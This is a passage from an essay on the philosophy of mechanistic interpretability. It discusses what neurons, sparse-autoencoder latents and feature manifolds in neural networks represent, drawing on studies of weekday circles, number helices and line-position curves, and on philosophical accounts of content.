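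Even with a suitable map, accuracy can't be the only standard for choosing which algorithm describes a network. If a network treats two different shapes as the same on one input, an algorithm that includes this exception matches the network better than one that doesn't. But under that algorithm the network's behavior no longer counts as an error, just as a longer disjunction removed the error of the neuron that fired for foxes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that misrepresentation depends on preferring a less accurate abstraction, perhaps because that abstraction is simpler or because the system tends to correct itself towards it.

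### Interventions on the cat-and-car neuron

Patching the cat-and-car neuron's activation from a run on a photograph of a car into a run on a photograph of a cat will often do nothing, because the activation is a single number and both photographs may produce the same one. Researchers would learn more by intervening on the neuron's connections to later neurons.

If switching the neuron off had the same effect on photographs of cats and of cars, such as an equal rise in the scores for landscapes, that would favour the content "cat or car". If cutting its connections to one group of later neurons harmed only the recognition of cats, and cutting its connections to another group harmed only the recognition of cars, that would favour two contents. If removing the neuron hardly mattered, but changing a direction spread over many neurons altered the score for "cat", it would be better to assign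 the content to the direction.

The neuron's effects may also depend on what else is active. Suppose *a* is our neuron's activation, *e* is an ear detector's and *w* is a wheel detector's. One later neuron computes ReLU(a + e − 1) and helps the network answer "cat", and another computes ReLU(a + w − 1) and helps it answer "car".

| Photograph and intervention | a | e | w | Later "cat" neuron | Later "car" neuron |
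|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat, *a* switched off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car, *a* switched off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach, *a* raised to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach, *a* raised to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of steering depends on its strength. At the neuron's usual activation of 1, steering does nothing to the beach photograph, which suggests the neuron has no content by itself. At twice that value, steering activates both later neurons, which suggests the neuron carries both contents. The second result matters less for normal use if the neuron never reaches 2 on a real photograph.

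The rows for cats and cars fit two descriptions of the neuron's content. The neuron may have two contents, since it contributes to "cat" beside an ear and to "car" beside a wheel. Or it may have one constant disjunctive content, "cat or car", which later neurons combine with further evidence, as a person might reason that something is a cat or a car, that it has ears, and that it is therefore a cat. Both descriptions predict every row of the table, and we already know all the weights, so no further intervention on this circuit would decide between them.

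The two descriptions disagree about errors. Imagine a photograph of a car with a roof ornament that activates the ear detector, so that the later "cat" neuron wrongly becomes active. If our neuron means "cat or car", its firing is correct and the error is elsewhere. If its signal to the later neuron means "cat", that signal is false. Switching off our neuron removes the wrong response, but so does switching off the ear detector. Further training on this photograph would also change both connections to the later neuron by the same amount, because both inputs have activation 1.

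## What do circles and other curved feature sets represent?

Unit 55 is hard to interpret because cats and cars have so little in common. The days of the week, by contrast, are related in an obvious way, and in several language models the activation vectors for the seven days lie in a circle, in calendar order. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for a curve or surface whose points stand for the values of a variable. A manifold's shape might help to determine its content, because relations between points on the circle, for example, could stand for relations between days.

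### Weekdays, numbers and positions in a line

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked whether some features need more than one direction. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or that never occur together, as dog breeds would if each had its own direction. To find features that can't be split, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger open model, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

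They then asked three models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Pairing each day with offsets of one to seven days gives 49 questions, and the same scheme gives 144 for months.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the calculation. In the other two models, the researchers found the plane that contains the circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tested points across the plane in Mistral, the angle around the circle determined which day the model started from.

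Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as generalised helices, which combine a coordinate that grows with the number and several circles that the number goes round at different rates. On a circle with a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 6 is at 216. Adding 7 and 6 gives 468 degrees, the same position as 108 degrees, which represents 3, the last digit of 13. Circles with other periods supply the rest of the answer. They conjecture that models add in this way, which they call the Clock algorithm, because it is more accurate than adding lengths along a line.

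*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it must compute how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that these averages lay along a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, also predicted the count almost perfectly. That result alone would have suggested that the model represents the count along a single direction.

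When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a text whose last line had 42 characters, inserting the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers explain the curve as a compromise between 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too much room, and a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

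Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposed a general account of such shapes. If φ(z) is the model's representation of the value z, they suggest that for nearby values

cosine of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where d is the distance between the values and g is a function that falls as the distance grows. Thursday's vector would then be closer to Friday's than to Saturday's because Friday is closer in time. If the hypothesis holds, a feature and its representation have the same geometry, which makes it tempting to read the content directly from the shape.

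### Circles from word counts

A model can learn such a circle without any task that involves dates. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took stretches of Wikipedia text and recorded only which of 10,000 common words occurred in each. They then trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild these lists. When the compressed lists had 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

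The months form a circle because January occurs with February and December more often than with August. Suppose that each month has a correlation of 0.5 with its two neighbours and of zero with the others. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data, then finds waves around the year. A wave with k cycles per year accounts for an amount of variation proportional to 1 + cos(30k°), which is 2 for k = 0, 1.87 for k = 1 and 1.5 for k = 2. The wave with no cycles gives every month the same value, so the strongest wave that distinguishes the months has one cycle. It comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine, and if we plot each month by its two values, the months are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

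Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that the same symmetry shapes the word vectors of simpler language models, and their predictions matched large models too. The shapes persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. They show that we should expect this if an underlying variable controls the statistics. For months, that variable is presumably the time of year, since words for weather and holidays also occur more often with some months than with others.

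Prieto and colleagues distinguish these circles from ones that a network needs for a calculation. In presence coding, as they call it, the network detects each value separately, and any geometry comes from correlations between the values. In a larger autoencoder, the directions for the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared. In value coding, the network stores a quantity to use in a calculation. They trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once so that there were no correlations to learn. The network learned the cities' coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only these coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only the coordinates.

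### Fourteen ways to match a circle to the week

Philosophers call a representation structural if relations among the vehicles represent relations among the things they stand for. On a paper map, for example, the distance between two dots represents the distance between two towns. Such a representation requires a structure-preserving map, a way of assigning things to vehicles so that the relations match. For weekdays, this means a function f from points to days such that

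p is next to q on the circle if and only if f(p) and f(q) are consecutive days.

Many functions satisfy this condition. We can assign any of the seven days to the first point, and the next point clockwise can then be either the day after or the day before. These two choices determine all the others, so there are 7 × 2 = 14 matchings. Three of them are:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
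| Calendar order | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
| Shifted by a day | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon |
| Reversed | Mon | Sun | Sat | Fri | Thu | Wed | Tue |

The circle's shape rules out most of the 5,040 ways to match seven days to seven points, but it doesn't determine which point is Monday. Knowing the distances between points, as well as which points are neighbours, doesn't help if the points are evenly spaced, because rotating or flipping the circle leaves every distance the same. Requiring that clockwise means later rules out the reversed matchings and leaves seven.

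The circles found in real models are less regular. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of between 44 and 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B, where equal spacing would give about 51. If the circle represents time, these uneven gaps can't determine which point represents Monday, because the days are equally far apart in time. They could only if the circle represented some other relation, such as how similar people's activities are on different days.

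Why, then, should we match the circle to days at all? In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that perception tells us only about the structure of the outside world. He argued that any collection of things has any structure we like, as long as there are enough of them, because we can always define suitable relations. For example, we could list the seven continents alphabetically and call two of them neighbours if they are adjacent in the list, or are the first and last. The continents then have the same structure as the circle. Shea similarly notes that while the rulers of colonial India paid for a huge survey to map the country, the pebbles on a London parade ground already had a structural correspondence to its towns and mountains, although nobody could have used them as a map.

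Newman's objection also applies to Modell's hypothesis unless we have an independent reason to choose a particular distance d. Whatever the activations are, we can define the distance between two values so that it matches the cosine between their activation vectors.

### Relations that a system exploits

The usual reply to Newman is that a structural correspondence contributes to content only if the system exploits it. On Shea's account, later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the system's tasks. Rats have place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and there is evidence that rats use these links to plan short routes. The links therefore represent that the places are close together.

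Shea contrasts this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We can define a relation among the calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator usually is. But no monkey compares one call with another in this way, so the calls don't represent height.

Exploitation explains why the weekday circle doesn't represent continents, but not which of the fourteen matchings between points and days is correct. Shea thinks correlation determines which place each place cell represents, since a cell fires when the rat is in that place. We can likewise say that a point on the circle represents Monday because the word "Monday" moves the activation there. The circle's structure can then explain why the relation between this point and the next represents the relation between Monday and Tuesday.

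In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies the requirement to language models in two parts, one of which is whether later processing responds to the relations between activation vectors, not just to each vector on its own. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They extracted a vector that a model added when it completed "Poland" with "Warsaw". Adding the same vector for other countries often shifted the model's output towards their capitals, although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

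The other part is whether the correspondence explains the model's success. A circle of months might match the calendar only because it matches how people use the names of months, in which case the match with word statistics could explain the success by itself. Williams argues that what counts as success depends on training. A model trained only to predict the next token succeeds when it gives the most likely continuation, but one trained further on human ratings can also have the task of giving true answers. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, answering "Warsaw" would still be a success for the first model but not for the second.

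Williams suggests changing a model's geometry to match either the world or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. This could work for weekdays, because people probably mention Saturday with Sunday more often than Sunday with Monday, although each pair is a day apart. Spacing the points on the circle evenly would match the calendar better, while moving Saturday and Sunday closer together would match the texts better. Chen and colleagues ran half of such a test in 2023. When they moved activations for cities away from the correct latitude and longitude, two models became worse at naming the cities' countries, but they did not try the same with word statistics.

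Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that language models use several formats at once. In a nominal format, the relations between vehicles represent nothing, as when words are assigned arbitrary numbers. In an analogue format, the relations between vehicles mirror relations among the things represented. A structural representation also requires the system to compute with those relations. Mallory thinks that attention heads, the components that combine information from different places in a text, make this possible by comparing activation vectors with dot products. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress the text into a single vector and have no such operation.

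Corey Maley disputes both the distinction between analogue and structural representation and Mallory's definition of a structural match in a 2026 article, *Structural representation is analog representation*. Mallory required each vehicle in the match to stand for a different thing, but Maley argues that two can stand for the same thing, as the activations for "Mon" and "Monday" might. Mallory now agrees with him on this but keeps the distinction. An analogue arrangement can be useful even if nothing computes with its relations, because a small disturbance to it causes only a small error. I think the distinction is worth keeping for language models, because word statistics can produce a circle whether or not anything uses it.

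### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does month arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does not rotate along the month circle, which would be the natural way to use the circle and would mean starting at August and going halfway round.

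Their strongest evidence comes from patching, in which they copied the part of the layer 18 activation vector that carries the result from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem. In over 60 per cent of these trials, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 (here 14 or 114), and it never answered with a month. Questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15, depending on whether the sum was 3 or 15. These two numbers are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the model wasn't using that circle at this stage. The circle for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the result.

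The errors also fit addition better than rotation. Rotating past December should be no harder than rotating past June, but the model did much worse when the sum went beyond the end of the cycle:

| Task | Accuracy when the sum stays within the cycle | Accuracy when it goes beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Groups of these neurons write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which are the circles for numbers, not months. So the model seems to use circles, but the relations it uses are those among numbers.

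On this task, then, the month circle fails the test for structural representation, because distances around it play no part in the calculation. This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, and not only because they used different models. Moving the activation to the point for Friday makes the model calculate from Friday, but the same would happen if the points for the seven days were scattered at random, as long as later layers could tell them apart. The intervention shows that later layers respond to the point, which is a good reason to say that the point represents Friday, but it doesn't show that they respond to how far Friday is from the other days.

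The addition mechanism treats the fourteen ways of matching days to points on the circle differently. Rotation would work equally well if we shifted every day by one, but addition requires Monday to be 1 and Tuesday to be 2. Something still has to connect the word "Monday" with the number 1, so that link is causal and doesn't come from the shape of the circle. Feucht and colleagues tested only questions about later days, months and hours, so a model might still use the circle to judge how far apart two months are.

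The curve for line position does much better on the same test. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the line's width onto the curve for the current count, with a fixed offset between them. The dot product of the two vectors is largest when the difference between the counts is within a certain range, and several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain. These heads respond to a relation between two points, and the relation represents the space left on the line. Williams's worry about text and world doesn't arise here, because character counts are facts about the text itself, and training rewards predicting line breaks correctly.

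### One content or one for each point?

At any one token, the activation is at a single point on the curve, and what the curve represents on that occasion depends on the point. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer represents one temperature at a time. It is harder to say whether every point on the curve has content or only a few do.

Engels and colleagues thought that the weekday circle in Mistral might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that the distance between two points along a model's curve matches the distance between the output probabilities those points produce. This evidence suggests that a point between Monday and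 Tuesday has an intermediate content.

Gupta and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this for weekdays. When they moved the activation steadily round the circle in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly between days. The smooth change reported by Wurgaft and colleagues appeared only when they intervened in a late layer, close to the output. They also looked for inputs that would put the activation between two days:

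- **Time of day:** Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases with nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as phrases such as "late evening". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a different direction, which did track the time of day, changed it by one to two hours.
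- **Uncertainty:** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, and not round towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text:** In tens of thousands of excerpts that ended in a weekday, the surrounding text shifted all seven points together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

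The weekday circle seems to have seven contents, one for each day, and distance from the centre may indicate how certain the day is. Moving the activation to a point between the days has effects, but, as with the patching illusion, these are weak evidence that the point has content if ordinary inputs never put the activation there.

Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, and that part of the pattern comes from the words for the weekdays themselves. Weekdays are also a discrete set, so they may be a poor guide to colours or temperatures. For line position, texts include every count from 1 to 150, and one rule can assign a count to each position on the curve, which is the kind of rule Millikan requires for a family of signs. A point on that curve still represents one count, but as a member of a system that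 covers all of them.

### Cutting a curve into latents

A sparse autoencoder has only straight directions, so it needs several to cover a curve. Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found ten latents for the 150 character counts. One was active for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for roughly 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents were active, and their relative strength indicated the position between them. This resembles the overlapping zones that Hinton and colleagues described, where a pattern of active units is more precise than any single unit.

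The penalty on activity favours dividing a circle into more pieces. Suppose the activations lie on a flat circle of radius 1, and n latents have evenly spaced directions around it. A point that lies exactly on one latent's direction needs an activation of 1. A point halfway between two latents needs both, and their activations add up to 1/cos(180°/n), which is 1.41 for four latents, 1.05 for ten and 1.01 for twenty. More latents always reduce the penalty, but the gain soon becomes so small that the extra latents are more useful elsewhere in the dictionary. So the number of pieces depends partly on the penalty and the size of the dictionary. For character counts, however, Gurnee and colleagues found the same family of latents in dictionaries of different sizes, which is some evidence that the division isn't arbitrary.

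Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways a sparse autoencoder can capture a curve well. A small, fixed group of latents can span the whole region that contains the curve, or each latent can cover its own stretch with little overlap. In the poor outcome, which they call dilution, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the curve. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. The latents needed to rebuild a curve far outnumbered the dimensions it occupied.

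If many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well, two sparse autoencoders trained from different starting weights may learn different latents for the same curve, which helps explain some of the earlier results. The curve also helps explain why steering with single latents often works badly, since moving along one latent's direction takes the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues recommend grouping latents by how they fire together, because comparing directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss latents that cover different parts of one curve. Bhalla and colleagues' method recovered groups for colour, temperature and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of measurement error in scientific text.

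A single latent on a curve may seem to have a disjunctive content, such as "35 or 36 or 37" and so on up to 55 characters, but an obvious property, a range of counts, covers the whole list. The unnamed-property answer therefore works better here than it did for cats and cars. Latents whose triggers are spread out are harder cases. On the curve for years, Bhalla and colleagues found latents that fired once every ten years, following the last digit. The list "1957 or 1967 or 1977" can seem arbitrary because the shared property, ending in 7, is easy to miss. A researcher who tested such a latent only on years from the 1970s would have labelled it "1977".

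## Is there one correct way to divide a network's activity into contents?

Ten latents can cover the curve that represents 150 character counts, and twenty could too. Some researchers think that a trained network's activity has one correct division, which better tools will find. Others think that the division depends on how the network uses its activity, or on what researchers want to explain. If it depends on what researchers want to explain, even complete knowledge of InceptionV1 could leave several good answers to what unit 55 represents.

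### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour. This "ur-explanation" consists of the steps that lead from input to output, described in terms of the variables the network computes with. They call an account "explanatorily faithful" only if it matches what the network computes at each layer as well as predicting its outputs.

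In an appendix to a longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view with an argument from the success of science. Nobody can see electrons, but theories that mention them make many accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about inputs that were not in their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a successful network's variables probably correspond to things in the world, and that its ur-explanation is unique. They then apply the argument to researchers' accounts of a network. If an account correctly predicts the network's activations layer by layer, and its variables pass causal tests, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

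A network's success is good evidence that something in it tracks cats and cars, but not that there is only one correct way to divide its activity into contents. A network with the neurons n1 and n2 can be exactly as successful as one with a cat neuron and a car neuron, so its accuracy can't show whether its variables are "cat" and "car" or their sum and difference.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that researchers can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. This makes the uniqueness of the ur-explanation harder to defend, because an ur-explanation is an idealisation that can be more or less precise. A very precise one would include the cat-and-car neuron's response to two foxes as part of what the neuron does. A rougher one would treat the response as noise, which is the only way it could count as an error.

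Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a more limited realist claim. They think some directions in language models work like concepts, because each responds to many presentations of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages. Its strongest activations occurred only for that bridge, which is evidence against the rival contents "bridge" and "famous landmark".

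Beckmann and Queloz also require a feature to play a causal role, since any system that compresses its data well will have variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. On their account, a model learns to distinguish two things only if doing so helps it predict the next token, so it is unlikely to have a feature for a contrived content like "cat mentioned on a Tuesday". This doesn't rule out "cat or car", which could help with some predictions. They also say that some features may match no human concept.

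### Rival explanations of one small network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's second argument assumes that a bad explanation would be unlikely to pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They trained the networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or, in one case with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

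A simple network shows how rival explanations can arise. It has two hidden neurons, p = A + B and q = ReLU(A + B − 1), and it answers "yes" when p − 2q is above ½.

| A | B | p | q | p − 2q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

On one interpretation, p represents "A or B" whenever it is above zero, q represents "A and B", and the network answers "yes" if "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. On another, p represents "exactly one of A and B" when its value is 1, and the network outputs this. Both interpretations fit every row. But if we patch in p = 2 from the last row and q = 0 from the second, the network computes 2 and answers "yes", as the first interpretation predicts. The second predicts "no", so the patch rules it out.

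Patching did not always identify a single explanation in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. Two different algorithms each passed all the patching tests in the same network, and several groups of neurons fitted the same algorithm. Several parts of a network could also reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations. The explanations were real alternatives to each other, because the researchers had fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification they allowed.

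These results show that the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, even with complete access to the network. They leave open whether further evidence could rule out all but one. Méloux and colleagues discuss two possible responses, adopting stricter tests or accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network.

### Features first, or use first?

In a 2024 essay, Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent some of the properties they use along directions in activation space. The strong claim is that everything a network computes with has such a direction. Smith thought the evidence for the weak claim was good. But finding many such directions doesn't show that networks use nothing else, and Smith counted the circular features that Engels and colleagues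 found as evidence against the version of the strong claim that allows only single directions.

Smith also doubted that people could understand each direction on its own. A computer program that repeats a step ten times may use a counter to stop after the tenth. The counter has a precise role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had a direction for such a counter, researchers who looked only at the text that activated it would probably find a mixture of unrelated passages and call the direction polysemantic.

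Smith's alternative, which comes from Wittgenstein, is that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Smith had studied latents that helped small language models track whether a noun was singular or plural. The text that most strongly activated these latents suggested narrower meanings, which didn't describe what the latents did in that task. If a latent has different uses in different tasks, it may have no single content across the whole network.

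Some knowledge may have no vehicle of its own. Smith took this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Picturing the board can't fully explain how someone chooses a chess move, because choosing a move on the pictured board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point a process has to choose without consulting another picture. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. No internal state has to represent that reason, so even a complete catalogue of AlphaZero's features could leave it out.

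Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept much of this. They don't assume that features are directions, and a loop counter is clearly a variable that a program computes with. AlphaZero's search is a harder case for them, because they limit mechanistic explanations to the neural network itself, and the search is a separate procedure that uses the network. But that AlphaZero uses search is still a fact about how the whole system chooses its moves. Smith's argument is therefore stronger against treating a list of directions as a complete account of a network than against the idea that there are facts about how the network works.

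Smith wrote in the essay's title that the strong hypothesis "could be wrong", but later judged that "wrong" would have been a better choice. The main reason was a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature comes to be about the concept. A defender could answer that the feature's causes and effects make it about the concept, but this concedes Smith's point that use comes first. Smith still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a model, but not for finding its true variables.

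### Are latents parts of meanings?

A separate question is whether latents combine into larger meanings, as "unmarried" and "man" might combine into "bachelor". Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers the view that a word's meaning in a language model consists of features. For example, the vector for "king" might combine *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. One argument for this view is that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector by adding up latents, so the latents must be its parts.

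Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that latents can be parts of a vector without being parts of its meaning. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and we can rebuild many words from shared columns. But the columns reflect the font and the layout, not what the words mean.

The analogy is a good objection to arguments that rely on reconstruction alone. It is weaker against experiments that test whether the network uses a latent, because nobody reads by recognising these columns, whereas a network's later layers may respond to a latent's direction. If they do, the latent is more like a letter or a word ending than an arbitrary strip of paper.

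Grindrod then looked at the latents themselves, using the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues made for their one-layer model. Near the start of *Moby Dick*, the narrator speaks of "growing grim" about the mouth. Four latents made a noticeable contribution to the vector for "growing":

| What the latent seems to respond to | Activation, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" and its other forms | 45% |
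| Words that come before "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words that end in "-ing" | 12% |
| Verbs about the body | 8% |

All four fit the sentence, but they don't look like the parts of a definition, because the latent for "grow" already contains most of the meaning. Grindrod connects this with a problem Fodor raised. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else should be a possible meaning by itself, but anything that picks out red already implies colour. Latents make the problem worse because they come in degrees, and it is hard to say what halving the *royal* part of "king" would produce.

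One example from a tiny model proves little, and Grindrod chose it because so few latents were active. But latents sampled at random from the larger model Gemma 2 2B also looked unlike basic meanings. They included latents for air conditioning, sports injuries and video compression standards.

Grindrod prefers holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Two activation spaces capture the same meaning for a word to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the spaces' dimensions differ. Latents can be added to this network, with neighbours of their own. This view has the same limit as Churchland's state-space semantics, since a pattern of relations doesn't determine which things in the world the related items are about.

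The proposal also requires that features be countable. Between any two directions there is a third, so a continuous space would seem to contain infinitely many features. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*. That seems right, but researchers can test such cases instead of relying on intuition. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary text produced no activations in the gaps between the seven weekday points. The curve for line position, by contrast, had a content for every count from 1 to 150.

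### Is content only a gloss?

Egan's view would make much of this dispute unnecessary. On this view, the theory of a brain area consists of the mathematical function it computes, the structures and steps that compute it, and what its states normally correlate with. Content is a "gloss" that researchers add to make the theory easier to understand. For unit 55, the theory would include its weights and its responses to cats and cars. We would then choose between "cat or car" and "cat, and also car" based on which helps readers more.

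Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs Egan's argument and answers it on its own terms. According to Egan, content belongs to the theory only if it meets two conditions:

- Scientists use it to distinguish one state from another, so that a change in content would be a change in the system.
- A natural relation determines it, not the researchers' convenience.

Heemskerk thinks Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques meets both. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each face cell multiplied these numbers by 50 numbers of its own and added the results. One type of cell responded mainly to shape and the other mainly to appearance, but both performed the same calculation. Chang and Tsao therefore distinguished them by what they responded to in the world.

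Egan could answer that dot products with different sets of numbers are different functions. Heemskerk replies that mathematics doesn't explain why a cell has its particular numbers, and that the cell has them because they match certain aspects of faces. If this reply succeeds, it should also apply to artificial neurons, since in many networks they all apply the same function to a weighted sum and differ only in their weights and constants.

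For the second condition, Heemskerk appeals to what the system can detect and decode. Suppose a brain cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 for blue, but later cells treat every rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher could tell the colours apart from the cell's activity, but the brain could not, so the difference isn't part of the content. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao showed mainly what researchers could decode. Their claim that the brain decodes faces the same way still needs testing. In an artificial network, researchers can check such a claim directly.

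This constraint rules out some contents for unit 55. If the unit's activation is the same for a cat and a car, later layers can't use it alone to tell them apart, so the content of its signal taken alone can't be "cat". But the constraint leaves open whether the unit has the single content "cat or car" or two contents that other neurons help to separate. So Egan may be right about that choice, even if Heemskerk is right that content in general is more than a gloss.

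### Several real patterns

Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" offers a position between a single correct division and one that researchers choose freely. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item, even if no one has noticed the pattern. Two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and both patterns can be real if each supports better predictions than chance.

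We can apply this to the neuron that fired for 60 cats, 38 cars and 2 foxes. Suppose the researchers used 10,000 photographs and already know what each one shows. The collection has 50 foxes, and the neuron fired for every cat and car in it. Naming one category out of about 1,000 takes 10 bits, and picking out one photograph as an exception takes 14 bits.

| Description of when the neuron fires | Exceptions | Total bits |
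|---|---|---|
| A list of the 100 photographs | 100 | 1,400 |
| "Car" | 62 | 878 |
| "Cat or car or fox" | 48 | 702 |
| "Cat" | 40 | 570 |
| "Cat or car" | 2 | 48 |

All four rules are shorter than the list, so each identifies a real pattern, but "cat or car" is by far the shortest. Adding "fox" makes the description longer, because the rule then wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire for 48 more foxes. Compression can therefore stop a disjunction from growing, which a theory of best correlation could not do. But the result depends on the data. If the collection had contained only the two foxes that made the neuron fire, the longest disjunction would have given the shortest description, at 30 bits.

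Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Dennett holds that there is something to discover, but he doesn't think only one description of it is correct. He also agrees with Egan that researchers may choose a description for their own purposes, though he denies that every description is equally available. "Patterned item" would be a poor description of this neuron whatever researchers wanted to explain.

But compression is not enough to give a pattern content. Grindrod's paper columns would also shorten a description of the printed pages, so they are real patterns in the print. Whether a pattern shows what a network represents depends on what data it compresses. Those data should include how later layers respond and when the network succeeds or fails, as well as which photographs activate a neuron.

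### Comparing divisions

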